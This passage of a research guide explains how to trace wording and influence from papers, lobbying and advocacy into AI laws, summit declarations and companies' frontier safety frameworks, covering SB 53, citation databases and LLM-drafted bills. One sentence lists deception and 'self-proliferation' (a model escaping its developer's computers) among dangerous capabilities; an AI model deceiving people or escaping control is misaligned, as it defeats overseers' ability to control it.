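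The number of organisations making a request is a poor guide to the number of independent sources. CCIA and DigitalEurope both asked for a delay "until at least 12 months after relevant" documents were available. The shared seven-word phrase suggests that one copied the other or that an organisation belonging to both supplied the text. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl think insurers, not technology companies, were mainly responsible for the change concerning automated decisions about people.

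The comparison can't show how often companies succeeded, because it is organised around changes the Commission made. Even so, some of the quoted requests went further than the proposal. Meta wanted to pause the whole AI Act, and DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems. A list of every request, including the failures, would give a success rate. Submissions from consumer and civil-rights groups would show whether anyone else had asked for the same changes.

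The Commission called its GDPR changes a "face-lift" and defends its wider deregulation programme as a way to make Europe more competitive. That aim would explain why it agreed with industry on many points, but companies had also been making the competitiveness argument for years.

The proposal still needed the approval of Parliament and the member states. By January 2026 the Social Democrats in Parliament had called it unacceptable, far-right parties had backed it, and Malta had asked for more time to examine it. Legislators could restore the database duty or change the length of the delay, so a request that matches the Commission's proposal may still not end up in the law. To trace the adopted text, a researcher would compare it with the proposal and collect the requests that lobbyists made after November 2025. Companies usually write new requests at each stage, as they did for successive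 drafts of the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI.

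## Following citations from research to policy

Legislative staff can rely on a study without copying any of its sentences. A text-matching program would miss the connection, but a footnote naming the study would reveal it. Citation tracing follows these references from one document to the next. The references remain when the text is reworded or translated, and they usually show which document came first.

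Following citations misses any source that nobody acknowledges. Statutes rarely cite anything except other laws, so tracing research into a statute usually requires going through related documents, such as committee analyses and commissioned reports. A citation also doesn't show what the writers took from the source, or even that they read it.

### Databases of policy citations

Overton, a commercial database launched in 2019, is the largest index of policy documents. Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, describe how it works (Adie works for the company). A program visits the websites of selected governments, intergovernmental bodies, think tanks and charities, downloads their documents, and extracts the title, date and references. The documents range from white papers to parliamentary transcripts. The program identifies cited papers by searching Crossref, a registry of DOIs, the permanent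 identifiers that publishers give to articles. It doesn't count scholarly references without a DOI, as *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) points out.

By June 2025 the database held 17.5 million documents. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, found scholarly references in only 7.7% of them and references to other policy documents in 10.6%. Many of the documents are of kinds that seldom have references, so the low percentages don't mean that governments ignore research. A few documents also account for much of the total number of scholarly references; 99% of documents have 32 or fewer, and one document has 14,633.

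Governments published 86% of the documents and think tanks 6%. Most of the collection dates from 2009 or later, and American sources dominate it. The program can match a reference to another policy document only if that document is in the database too. Overton has no source category for companies, so tracing company safety policies would require another collection. The database may also miss many AI preprints (papers that researchers post online before peer review), because the field's main preprint server registers its DOIs outside Crossref.

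### Which think tanks get cited

In *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) used Overton to map citations among 231 American think tanks and more than 100 government bodies from 1998 to September 2021. The policy documents cited by government came mostly from other government bodies if they had no scientific references, but most often from think tanks if they did. Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control.

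The team then built a network of the think tanks alone, with an arrow from one to another for each pair in which the first cites the second. They measured a think tank's position in two ways:

- *In-degree* is the number of citations it receives from the others.
- *Eigenvector centrality* gives more weight to citations from think tanks that are themselves central.

If aᵢⱼ is the number of times think tank i cites think tank j, and λ is a constant, the eigenvector centrality of j is:

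xⱼ = (1/λ) × Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ

Two think tanks with 50 citations each have the same in-degree, but the one cited by better-connected organisations has the higher eigenvector centrality.

Think tanks that cited science in a larger share of their documents were more central on both measures. The pattern held for left-leaning, right-leaning and non-ideological organisations, after adjusting for age, revenue, location and number of documents. Kim, Furnas and Wang acknowledge that this is only an association. The type of document may explain it, because research reports have reference lists and attract citations, whereas opinion pieces usually don't. A think tank that publishes mostly reports would therefore cite science in a larger share of its documents and also be more central.

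The study calls centrality a measure of influence, but a footnote limits this to influence within the citation network. The footnote lists channels the network doesn't capture, including lobbying, private briefings and staff who move into government. A think tank that drafts clauses for a senator could therefore affect a law without being cited. The data also end before governments began writing most of their rules on frontier AI.

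### Evidence in comments on AI rules

Citations can also show what evidence outsiders offer to regulators. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined comments on 40 potential US regulations on AI, including proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. They removed supplementary files, copies from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, which reduced the set from 13,698 comments to 2,664.

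A language model extracted each sentence that referred to a source, along with the source itself. It had separate instructions for footnotes, reference lists and hyperlinks, because many commenters link to a web page instead of citing it formally. The researchers checked the results against comments they had labelled by hand. About a fifth of the extracted citations were wrong, and the model missed 10% to 19% of the real ones. The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, government resources, legal sources and websites.

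The table shows how many sources each group cited for every one that a business cited in a comment of the same length.

| Commenters | All sources | Research articles | Government resources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | No clear difference |
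| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | No clear difference | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Companies cited less research in their comments than every other kind of organisation did. We would expect them to cite the most if they were using comments for "information capture", which means gaining control over regulators by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to worries about capture, though they note that companies also have advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

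The finding is useful, but counting sources doesn't measure how much information a comment provides. A company that describes unpublished tests of its own model has nothing to cite, and regulators lack this kind of knowledge. Businesses mostly cited websites, which may include technical reports, and the team excluded reports that commenters attached.

About 56% of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them made 55% of all such citations. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions, so self-citation isn't limited to industry.

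Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen the choices open to regulators, because these groups cited so many kinds of source. This claim goes further than the evidence, since they didn't examine what the commenters used their citations for. A campaign group can cite a statute, a news story and ten papers in support of a single demand.

### From the California report to SB 53

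In September 2024, after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three academics and policy experts for advice on regulating AI. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. SB 53 became law in September 2025. The path from the report's sources to its recommendations and then to the law is short enough to check by hand.

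Unusually for a statute, SB 53 acknowledges the report. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI policy documents. The law opens with findings, which explain why legislators acted but impose no duties. Two name the working group or its report. Another repeats 24 words from the report, the full text of one of its eight principles, and four more shorten or lightly edit other principles. One more shares nine consecutive words with the report's discussion of oil companies' climate research. Together, the references to the report and the shared wording leave no real doubt that the drafters borrowed from it.

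The links to the law's actual requirements are weaker.

| Subject | From an earlier source to the report | From the report to the law's findings | From the report to the law's requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety practices | Citation of an index that scores companies' transparency | Shared wording | Shared idea |
| Reporting incidents | Citation of a federal advisory committee's 2023 recommendation | Shared wording, with "incident" for "adverse event" | Shared idea: developers must report and the public may |
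| Protecting whistleblowers | Citation of an article on AI whistleblowers | Shared wording | Shared idea: protection can cover dangers that break no law |
| Outside evaluation | Citation of a proposal to protect independent testers | None: the drafters cut "third-party evaluations" | Partly shared idea: developers disclose outside evaluators' role |
| Updating thresholds | Citation of two works on how to set them | None | Shared wording and structure |

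The last row has the best evidence of borrowing in the requirements. Bommasani and colleagues list three practical considerations for choosing a threshold: how early a developer can know whether it applies, how complex it is to measure, and its "external verifiability". SB 53 requires a state department to consider the same three things, in the same order and with the same unusual phrase, when it recommends changes to the law's definitions. The report and the law could both have taken the list from one of the two works that the report cites at this point, so a researcher should check whether either work has it in this form.

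For incident reporting, the first link is not fully independent, because some of the report's authors also wrote the advisory committee's recommendation, according to a footnote in the report. Treating the two documents as agreement between separate groups would count some people twice.

The duty to publish safety practices has at least two other possible origins. One is SB 1047, which Senator Wiener also wrote and which would have required safety protocols. Another is companies' voluntary commitments, which SB 53 "codifies", according to a press release from Wiener's office. The report also mentions SB 1047's attempt to make safety practices public, so part of this idea may have gone from Wiener's first bill into the report and then into his second. The origin of the whistleblower protections also needs checking, because SB 53 dates from January 2025, two months before the draft report.

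Legislators also departed from the report. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general thresholds based on a company's size, but say a revenue threshold may suit a law meant to spare start-ups. SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators had raised this figure from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits to meet opponents' concerns. The same analysis says the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", though the bill adopts only some of them.

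Markus Anderljung, the lead author of the 2023 white paper on frontier AI, reviewed a draft of the report. A citation search would also miss this link, because the report's reference list doesn't include the white paper. Even a search for his name could fail, because the acknowledgements spell it "Anderjlung".

### Why documents cite

Writers cite a source because they used it, to support a decision they had already made, to argue against it, or out of courtesy. A database records all of these as the same link, so a researcher has to read the sentence around the citation to find out which reason applies.

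One test of whether a source was used is whether the sentence citing it could have been written without it. Bommasani and colleagues report that AI developers scored an average of 15% for transparency about their models' effects on society. They could not have written that without the index they cite, so they clearly used it. It is much harder to tell what each source contributed when several are cited for a general statement. For example, Bommasani and colleagues cite four works together on using compute thresholds as a first filter. Some may have shaped the argument, while others may be there to acknowledge colleagues.

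Rebuttals are usually easy to recognise. The report cites scholars who fear "transparency washing", in which companies disclose information but change nothing, and then explains how to avoid it. A citation count would record this as support for the scholars' view. Other citations only direct the reader elsewhere. A footnote in the Assembly committee's analysis recommends the report's pages on the problems of defining frontier models. The report advises there against using training compute alone, yet SB 53 defines a frontier developer by compute alone.

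Citing a source to justify a decision can look the same as using it to make one, and here dates help more than wording to tell them apart. SB 1047 included the proposal for published safety protocols before the working group existed, so SB 53's citation of the group's report can't show that the idea came from the report. Legislators had a good reason to cite the report anyway, because the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 had asked for it. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Office of Governor Newsom (2025) called it "responsive to the recommendations in the report".

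US agencies have a legal reason to cite comments they don't follow. Tran and colleagues describe research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text didn't change. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court. A sentence such as "we agree with the commenter and have revised the definition" is good evidence that an agency used a comment, but a researcher should still compare the old and new definitions.

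## Tracing wording in summit declarations and company safety policies

Summit declarations rarely cite their sources, and governments seldom publish the drafts, so researchers tracing a term usually have to compare the final texts in chronological order. "Dangerous capabilities" is a useful term to trace because a 2023 research paper explained it in detail, and later declarations, laws and company policies express much the same idea in different words.

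### "Dangerous capabilities" and the terms that replaced it

Toby Shevlane and 20 co-authors published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* in May 2023. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception, help with weapons, and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes from its developer's computers and earns money to run other AI systems. They wanted developers to test for these capabilities and delay or pause training if the results were worrying enough.

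| Text | Term | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | "dangerous capabilities" | Test for them, and delay or pause training if necessary |
| Anthropic's first policy, September 2023 | "ASL", for AI Safety Level | Pause scaling or delay release if safety procedures fall behind |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "potentially harmful capabilities" | Be open about plans to measure and reduce them |
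| Seoul company commitments, 21 May 2024 | "severe risks" that would be "intolerable" | Publish a "safety framework" with thresholds |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 22 May 2024 | "capabilities that could pose severe risks" | Work with governments to identify thresholds |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | None | Nothing new |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | "systemic risk tiers" based on capabilities | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
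| California's SB 53, September 2025 | "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | Publish how they set and assess thresholds |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None | Nothing specific |

In early September 2023 the British government planned to discuss systems with "potentially dangerous capabilities" at its summit. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU endorsed that November, has "potentially harmful capabilities" instead. Another delegation may have objected to "dangerous", or British officials may have softened the word themselves. Shevlane's paper could still be a source, because it also uses "harmful capabilities".

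At the Seoul summit, 16 organisations, mostly AI companies, signed the pledges in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The ministers' statement is in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Neither text contains the word "dangerous". The ministers instead listed abilities, starting with helping "non-state actors" obtain chemical or biological weapons and "their means of delivery". Both expressions are standard in arms control, and the statement cites the UN Security Council resolution best known for them. The diplomats may have taken the idea from AI researchers, but they described it in the language of arms control.

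The ministers also used a much rarer phrase, "autonomous replication and adaptation". The AI company Magic used it in its policy that July. Shevlane and colleagues called a similar ability "self-proliferation", so the phrase probably came from somewhere else. The early publications of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and used to be called ARC Evals, are a good place to look for a common source.

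Companies seem to have partly adopted the Seoul term "safety framework". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Of the nine that published their first policy after Seoul, seven put "framework" in the title, though OpenAI had already used the word in a title in December 2023. Of the twelve titles, only Anthropic's uses METR's earlier term, "responsible scaling policy". A search for that term would therefore miss most of the companies that may have followed METR's proposal.

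### Who borrowed from whom

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and METR published its general proposal for such policies later that month. This order doesn't show who borrowed from whom, because the two organisations had probably exchanged ideas and drafts before either published anything. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Anthropic developed its policy in collaboration with METR, and METR says it introduced the concept.

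*Model evaluation for extreme risks* had 21 authors, 13 of whom worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. When one of these companies later used the term "dangerous capabilities", it may have been repeating its own employees' vocabulary. Seven of the 21, including Markus Anderljung and Jade Leung, also worked on the July 2023 white paper on frontier AI, so the two papers aren't independent sources.

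Some of the authors also had links to governments. Paul Christiano belonged to the Alignment Research Center, where ARC Evals began, and joined the advisory board of Britain's AI taskforce in September 2023, the month Anthropic published its policy. Yoshua Bengio chaired the international scientific report that the ministers at Seoul promised to build on, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Either could have passed on a phrase in conversation.

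Governments and companies sometimes issued a text together. At Bletchley, the UK Government (2023) published a statement on safety testing in the names of political leaders and executives from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Both sides could have contributed to the wording, so it may make little sense to ask which one borrowed it.

Summit declarations and company policies then drew on each other. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes the Seoul commitments as inspired by the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, the same month as the commitments. Google signed the commitments, so its staff had probably seen a draft while finishing their own framework. Either text could be the source of any wording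 they share.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that company policies served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, where two of Shevlane's co-authors worked.) Companies now have to revise their policies to comply with those laws, so a phrase can go from a company's policy into a law and back into the company's next policy. Someone who compared only the law and the newest policy would conclude that the phrase came from the legislature.

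### Version histories and archived copies

Dated versions can help show which document used a phrase first. Anthropic lists the versions of its policy on a web page, with the date each took effect and, for some, a redline (a copy with every change marked). If a phrase appears in both SB 53 and Anthropic's policy, a researcher can check whether it was already in version 2.2, from May 2025. If it was, the company couldn't have copied it from the finished law, which passed in September, although it could have seen an early draft of the bill.

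Government pages change too. A February 2025 update to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added signatories, but AGORA's copy from September 2024 lists the original 16. The official page for the Bletchley Declaration was also updated in February 2025, so anyone quoting the declaration as a 2023 text should check it against an archived copy from that year.

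Companies sometimes change a policy without giving it a new version number. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks and found nine files that companies had replaced this way. Most of the changes were trivial, such as corrected spelling. But in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models its framework covers, leaving only models that *exceed* existing capabilities. Those words appear in the British government's definition of frontier AI but not in the Frontier Model Forum's original definition, so a researcher with only Meta's later file could easily trace its wording to the wrong one.

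A company's own list of changes isn't a reliable substitute for comparing the texts. Zhu examined 392 changes to commitments in eight revisions for which the company had published some explanation. For 64% of the changes, a reader of the explanation wouldn't have learned what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the explanation didn't even mention the type of commitment involved. The first figure is more dependable because it fell only from 67% when Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, while the second fell from 53%. Language models did much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently.

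No one appears to have published a text-similarity study of the summit declarations, or one that compares different companies' frameworks. Zhu's study is the closest, but it compares each framework with its own earlier versions and relies on readers' judgements about each commitment rather than a similarity score. Zhu has released the collected documents, so other researchers could run matching programs on them.

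### The same word with different duties

Such a program would find many shared terms, but companies can use the same term and promise different things. For example, OpenAI and Amazon both have a "critical" capability threshold. The table uses the passages that METR quotes from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and from Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework.

| When a model crosses the "critical" threshold | OpenAI | Amazon |
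|---|---|---|
| Can the company release it? | Only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Only with "appropriate" safeguards |
| Can the company keep developing it? | Not until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls | METR lists no commitment to stop |

OpenAI's commitment goes further because it applies before release, but it has exceptions. The company's leadership can accept any risk that remains after safeguards. According to Zhu, OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. Amazon decides for itself which safeguards are appropriate.

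Companies can also use the same label for different abilities. OpenAI uses "high", the level below "critical", for a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In the first version of its framework, Microsoft used "critical" for a model that made it much easier for low-skilled people to build a known biological or chemical weapon.

METR's comparison shows which subjects a policy covers, but its totals count strong and weak commitments together. It lists capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Those eight include OpenAI's policy, which contains an instruction to "halt further development", and NVIDIA's, which refers much more vaguely to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". The latest version of the comparison dates from December 2025, and several companies, including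 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have since replaced the policies it quotes.

Meta's replacement policy keeps the term "threshold" but changes what happens when a model reaches one, a change that counting the word would miss. Under the old version, Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. The changelog for the 2026 version gives the new response as "Deploy with mitigations." The new rule is more demanding in one respect, because Meta now requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attacks, but it allows a release that the old wording seemed to prohibit.

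Some companies endorsed the wording of the Seoul commitments without doing what they had promised. Twenty organisations have now joined the commitments, which include publishing a safety framework for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have published none, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

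### Wording that companies copy because of a law

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework that covers a list of subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and cybersecurity. Their frameworks will therefore have similar headings and repeat some of the law's terms. A company has to address these subjects even if no one there finds the arguments for them convincing, so the shared wording isn't evidence that an advocacy group or legislator persuaded the company.

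Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. In it, the company promises to publish a changelog, with its justifications, within 30 days of any material update. Zhu points out that this promise follows SB 53 almost word for word, except for the changelog, which the law doesn't require and which Zhu treats as a voluntary addition. But the changelog may also be there to comply with the EU code, which asks companies for one. The framework's own changelog also uses the EU's term "systemic risk", which suggests that Anthropic's staff wrote the document with both sets of rules in mind.

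xAI's framework of June 2026 shows the same EU influence on its wording. The company used to require that a model give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. In the new version it asks whether "each identified systemic risk" is acceptable, and the EU code contains the same four words. The legal wording replaced a number that outsiders could have checked.

Complying with a law can lead a company to promise less. Microsoft had planned to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft mentions aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations", and the EU code requires a review at least every twelve months.

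Signing the EU code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet the AI Act's binding requirements. A signatory's use of the code's wording is therefore also weak evidence that advocacy persuaded the company. Wording that a company adopted before the law existed, or that goes beyond what any law requires, would be better evidence. To find it, a researcher can remove the passages that match SB 53 or the EU code from a company's framework and compare the rest with advocacy papers.

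### When a term disappears

Comparing two versions of a policy shows roughly when a company chose to remove or replace a term, but the reason is usually harder to find. The change to Anthropic's promise to pause is unusually well documented. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards are in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, promises to delay development only when Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. The company explained at length why it no longer wanted to make stricter promises on its own.

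About five weeks later, version 3.1 mentioned pausing again. Anthropic said it had clarified that it remains "free to take measures such as pausing the development of our AI systems". This sentence only permits the company to do something it could have done anyway, but a program that searched for "pause" and related words might count it as a return of the old commitment.

Other terms have moved to less prominent places. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) puts its notes on AI Safety Levels, once central to the policy, in an appendix. Anthropic also removed its promises about security audits from the policy, but the compliance framework has a weaker version. A researcher should search a company's other documents before reporting that it has dropped a term.

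Deleting a small detail can matter more than dropping a well-known phrase. One version of Google DeepMind's safety policy set a threshold for AI that could substantially speed up AI research, "e.g. 2x" compared with the rates of 2020–24. The next version replaced this with "historical rates" and gave no number, while the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions. The threshold has the same purpose, but it is now harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed it.

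Missing terms are weaker evidence in summit declarations, because each host government drafts a new text. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the Paris statement as the Council sent it to delegations three days before the summit, doesn't mention frontier AI or thresholds. The Australian Government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* says the Paris statement builds on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, but the only direct connection is a short passage that praises the two summits and notes "the voluntary commitments launched there".

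The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) does not contain the words "frontier", "safety" or "risk". The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated on 10 February, nine days before the summit's leaders met, is nearly identical to the final version, so nobody removed the words in the last few days of negotiation. But the draft is marked "revised", so an earlier version might have contained them.

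One sentence in the New Delhi text may come from the 2023 Bletchley declaration. The Bletchley declaration called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent, while the New Delhi text says that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". If the drafters started from the older sentence, they changed risks to security aspects and urgent to important. But diplomats often write about deepening their understanding of something, so the drafters could have written the sentence independently.

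A simpler explanation for the missing terms is that the summits' subject had changed. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a shift from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to AI's real-world effects at New Delhi. The list of signatories doesn't point to a dispute over the word "frontier" either. Britain, which had built the first summit around frontier AI, refused to sign the Paris statement, as did the United States, according to Business Standard (2025). Both later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which, like the Paris statement, doesn't mention frontier AI.

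The term "frontier AI" also survived in the title of a separate set of company pledges at the New Delhi summit, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. But *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies pledged other things, such as publishing data on how people use AI.

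## Inferring influence from shared wording

A researcher who claims that an advocacy paper influenced a law has to argue that the law's drafters took wording from the paper, and that the law's content would have been different if they hadn't. Either claim can be false even when the paper and the law contain the same sentence.

### From overlap to borrowing

The case for borrowing usually runs as follows:

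1. An earlier text and a later one share a piece of wording.
2. The later text's drafters could have seen the earlier one, or something derived from it, before they settled the wording.
3. The wording would probably not be in the later text unless they had taken it from there.
4. The drafters therefore probably borrowed it.

Dated documents often settle whether the drafters could have seen the earlier text. Most disputes are about whether the wording could have reached the later text some other way. The table lists six other ways and the sign in the text that would reveal each one.

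| Other explanation | Sign in the texts |
|---|---|
| Chance | Unrelated writers on the subject use the same words |
| Boilerplate | The words appear in the same legislature's bills on other subjects |
| Common source | An older text has the wording, and the later text keeps details of it that the supposed source lacks |
| Shared authors | The match extends to one person's habits, such as a way of numbering lists, that also appear in that person's other work |
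| Reverse flow | An earlier draft of the later text already has the wording, or the supposed source refers to that draft's clause numbers |
| Language model | Chatbots produce the wording when given the same task without the supposed source |

Two texts could well share a short official phrase by chance, such as the five words that a British minister had in common with the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2023, but the probability that they would share a 20-word definition by chance is negligible.

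Two bills can share a rare phrase even if neither was copied from the other. Linder and colleagues quote the openings of an Alaska bill and a North Carolina bill that both amend existing law by "adding" new material "to read", which is routine wording. Both also contain the more distinctive phrase "compact for a balanced budget". An interstate compact is an agreement that states generally join by enacting the same text, so the two bills probably match because both follow the compact.

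Boilerplate can also have legal effects. Wilkerson and colleagues counted provisions that set up commissions, require reports or protect whistleblowers as boilerplate because they recur in bills on many subjects. That made sense for a study of health reform, but AI campaigners have asked specifically for whistleblower protections. Discarding such clauses could hide a group's success, while keeping them could lead a researcher to credit the group with standard employment law. The researcher should compare the clause with whistleblower provisions in the state's other laws and examine any wording that those provisions don't contain.

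A phrase missing from one text can help identify a common source. Suppose a technical standard defines an AI incident as "a malfunction, misuse or loss of control", an institute's paper shortens this to "a malfunction or misuse", and a later law has the full phrase. The paper may be closer to the law in date, but the law's drafters can't have got "loss of control" from it. They probably used the standard, or another text that kept those words.

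Two members of the US House of Representatives who have never discussed AI could introduce the same clause because the same attorney wrote both bills. Shared authorship is routine in the House, where the Office of Legislative Counsel turns members' ideas into bills. The office had 78 attorneys in 2025. It prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023–24, nearly three times as many as members introduced, according to *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026).

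Wording that passes from government to outside groups is easy to miss when officials show a draft to outside experts in private. If an institute publishes its comments before the government publishes the bill, the government's own wording will first appear in public under the institute's name.

### When a language model drafts the text

Drafters can now also get wording from a chatbot. Politico reported in August 2026 that congressional staff and outside groups were drafting legislation with Claude and ChatGPT. According to Stan, four staffers said that using AI was becoming routine in the House, and someone who had advised the Office of Legislative Counsel said its lawyers spent longer fixing such bills than they would have spent writing them. Stan's article and Moon's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (2026) both summarise Politico's report, so they don't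 independently confirm it. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials, which is enough to establish that the practice exists but not how many bills it affects.

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) give statistical evidence for other kinds of parliamentary text in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, which studies written statements to the British Parliament and motions in the Swedish one. They took 1,400 texts in each language from before chatbots were widely available, had a language model summarise them, and had models write new texts from the summaries. They then trained a program to tell the real texts from the generated ones, ran it on later texts, up to April 2026, and found a steady increase in undisclosed use of language models in both parliaments from 2022 onwards.

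Nobody knows for certain which of the recent texts came from a model, so the team used texts from just before ChatGPT's release to measure how often human writing is wrongly flagged. That check can't account for politicians who have since picked up words common in chatbot output. The trend is still plausible, and there is no obvious reason people who use a chatbot for motions would avoid it for bills.

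Chatbots make shared wording weaker evidence of borrowing because their models learn from the same public papers. Suppose aides in two states each ask a chatbot to define a frontier model, and both get a definition close to the one in a well-known institute's paper. Their bills will resemble each other and the paper, even if neither aide has heard of the institute. If the model reproduced the institute's sentence from its training data, the aides borrowed the paper's wording indirectly. If the model assembled a typical definition from hundreds of papers, no single paper is the source. In both cases, a researcher would be wrong to infer that the institute had been in touch with the aides.

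A researcher can test this explanation by giving several chatbots the drafter's task many times, without the institute's text and with web search turned off. If the supposed marker turns up in 40 of 200 answers, it is poor evidence that a drafter read the paper. If it never turns up, the explanation is much less likely, though a different prompt might have produced the marker. The chatbots should be ones available when the bill was being prepared, because newer models may have learned the wording from the law itself. Publication dates can also help, since a model can't recall a paper that came out after its training data ends.

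Programs that detect machine-written text are less useful here. They are less reliable on short passages, and a positive result wouldn't show where the model got a particular phrase.

### From borrowing to influence

If the evidence of borrowing is good, the case for influence needs three premises:

1. The drafters borrowed the wording from a group's text.
2. The wording affects what the law requires or allows.
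3. Without the group or its text, the law would not have had equivalent content.

However, legislators may have chosen the policy before the group's text arrived. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that this is normal. They point out that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, whereas lobbyists trying mainly to persuade would concentrate on the undecided. They also doubt that lobbying is mainly a trade of campaign money for votes, because one study they cite estimated the extra contributions at only $180 per vote during debate on a 1985 farm bill, and because legislators give plenty of access to think tanks that have no campaign money to offer.

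Hall and Deardorff conclude that lobbyists mostly subsidise their allies. A legislator has few staff to cover many issues, while a lobbyist specialises in one or two issues. The lobbyist supplies research, news of what other members are planning, and labour such as drafting amendments, so that the legislator can do more towards a goal they share.

Suppose an institute sends a senator's office a finished bill that saves 50 hours of staff work. If the office spends a fifth of its time on AI and keeps that proportion, ten of the saved hours go to AI and 40 go to other issues. In an office that spends four-fifths of its time on AI, the same bill would free 40 hours for more work on AI.

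Extra work on the issue = hours saved × share of time the office gives to the issue

This is why Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to help their strongest allies most. They also compare typical lobbying to a matching grant, because an aide has to put in time to use the lobbyist's help. If the aide drops other work for the AI bill, AI gets more attention and other issues get less.

On this account, we would expect legislators to copy wording when they already wanted the policy. The lobbyist may still have had influence. Hall and Deardorff think lobbyists exert influence through the subsidy, because without it the ally might have introduced a weaker bill, a later one, or none. The researcher therefore has to ask both what the senator wanted and what the senator could have done without the institute's text. Earlier bills and speeches are good evidence of what the senator wanted, and the number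 of staff working on AI gives some idea of what the office could have written unaided. Persuasion is more plausible if the senator had no position until the institute's text arrived, but Hall and Deardorff expect such cases to be uncommon.

Drafters may also adopt a group's term but weaken the requirement attached to it. Suppose an institute proposes that developers "must not release a model with a dangerous capability until an independent auditor has approved its safeguards", and the law says that developers "must consider whether a model has a dangerous capability" before release. The institute supplied the term, but the law omits the ban and the auditor. Reporting that the law adopted the institute's proposal would be misleading, though the institute may still have had some influence if the law would otherwise have imposed no duty at all. To judge such a case, a researcher has to compare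 the verbs, exceptions, deadlines and penalties in the two texts.

Suppose an institute and a consumer group send legislators the same rule in different words, and the drafters use the institute's version. If the institute had sent nothing, the drafters would have used the consumer group's version, and companies would have had to do the same things. By the usual test, which is whether the law's content would have been different without the group, neither group influenced the content, although the rule might not exist if neither had proposed it. A researcher can avoid this result by crediting the groups jointly with influencing the content, and the institute alone with the wording.

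### Influence without shared wording

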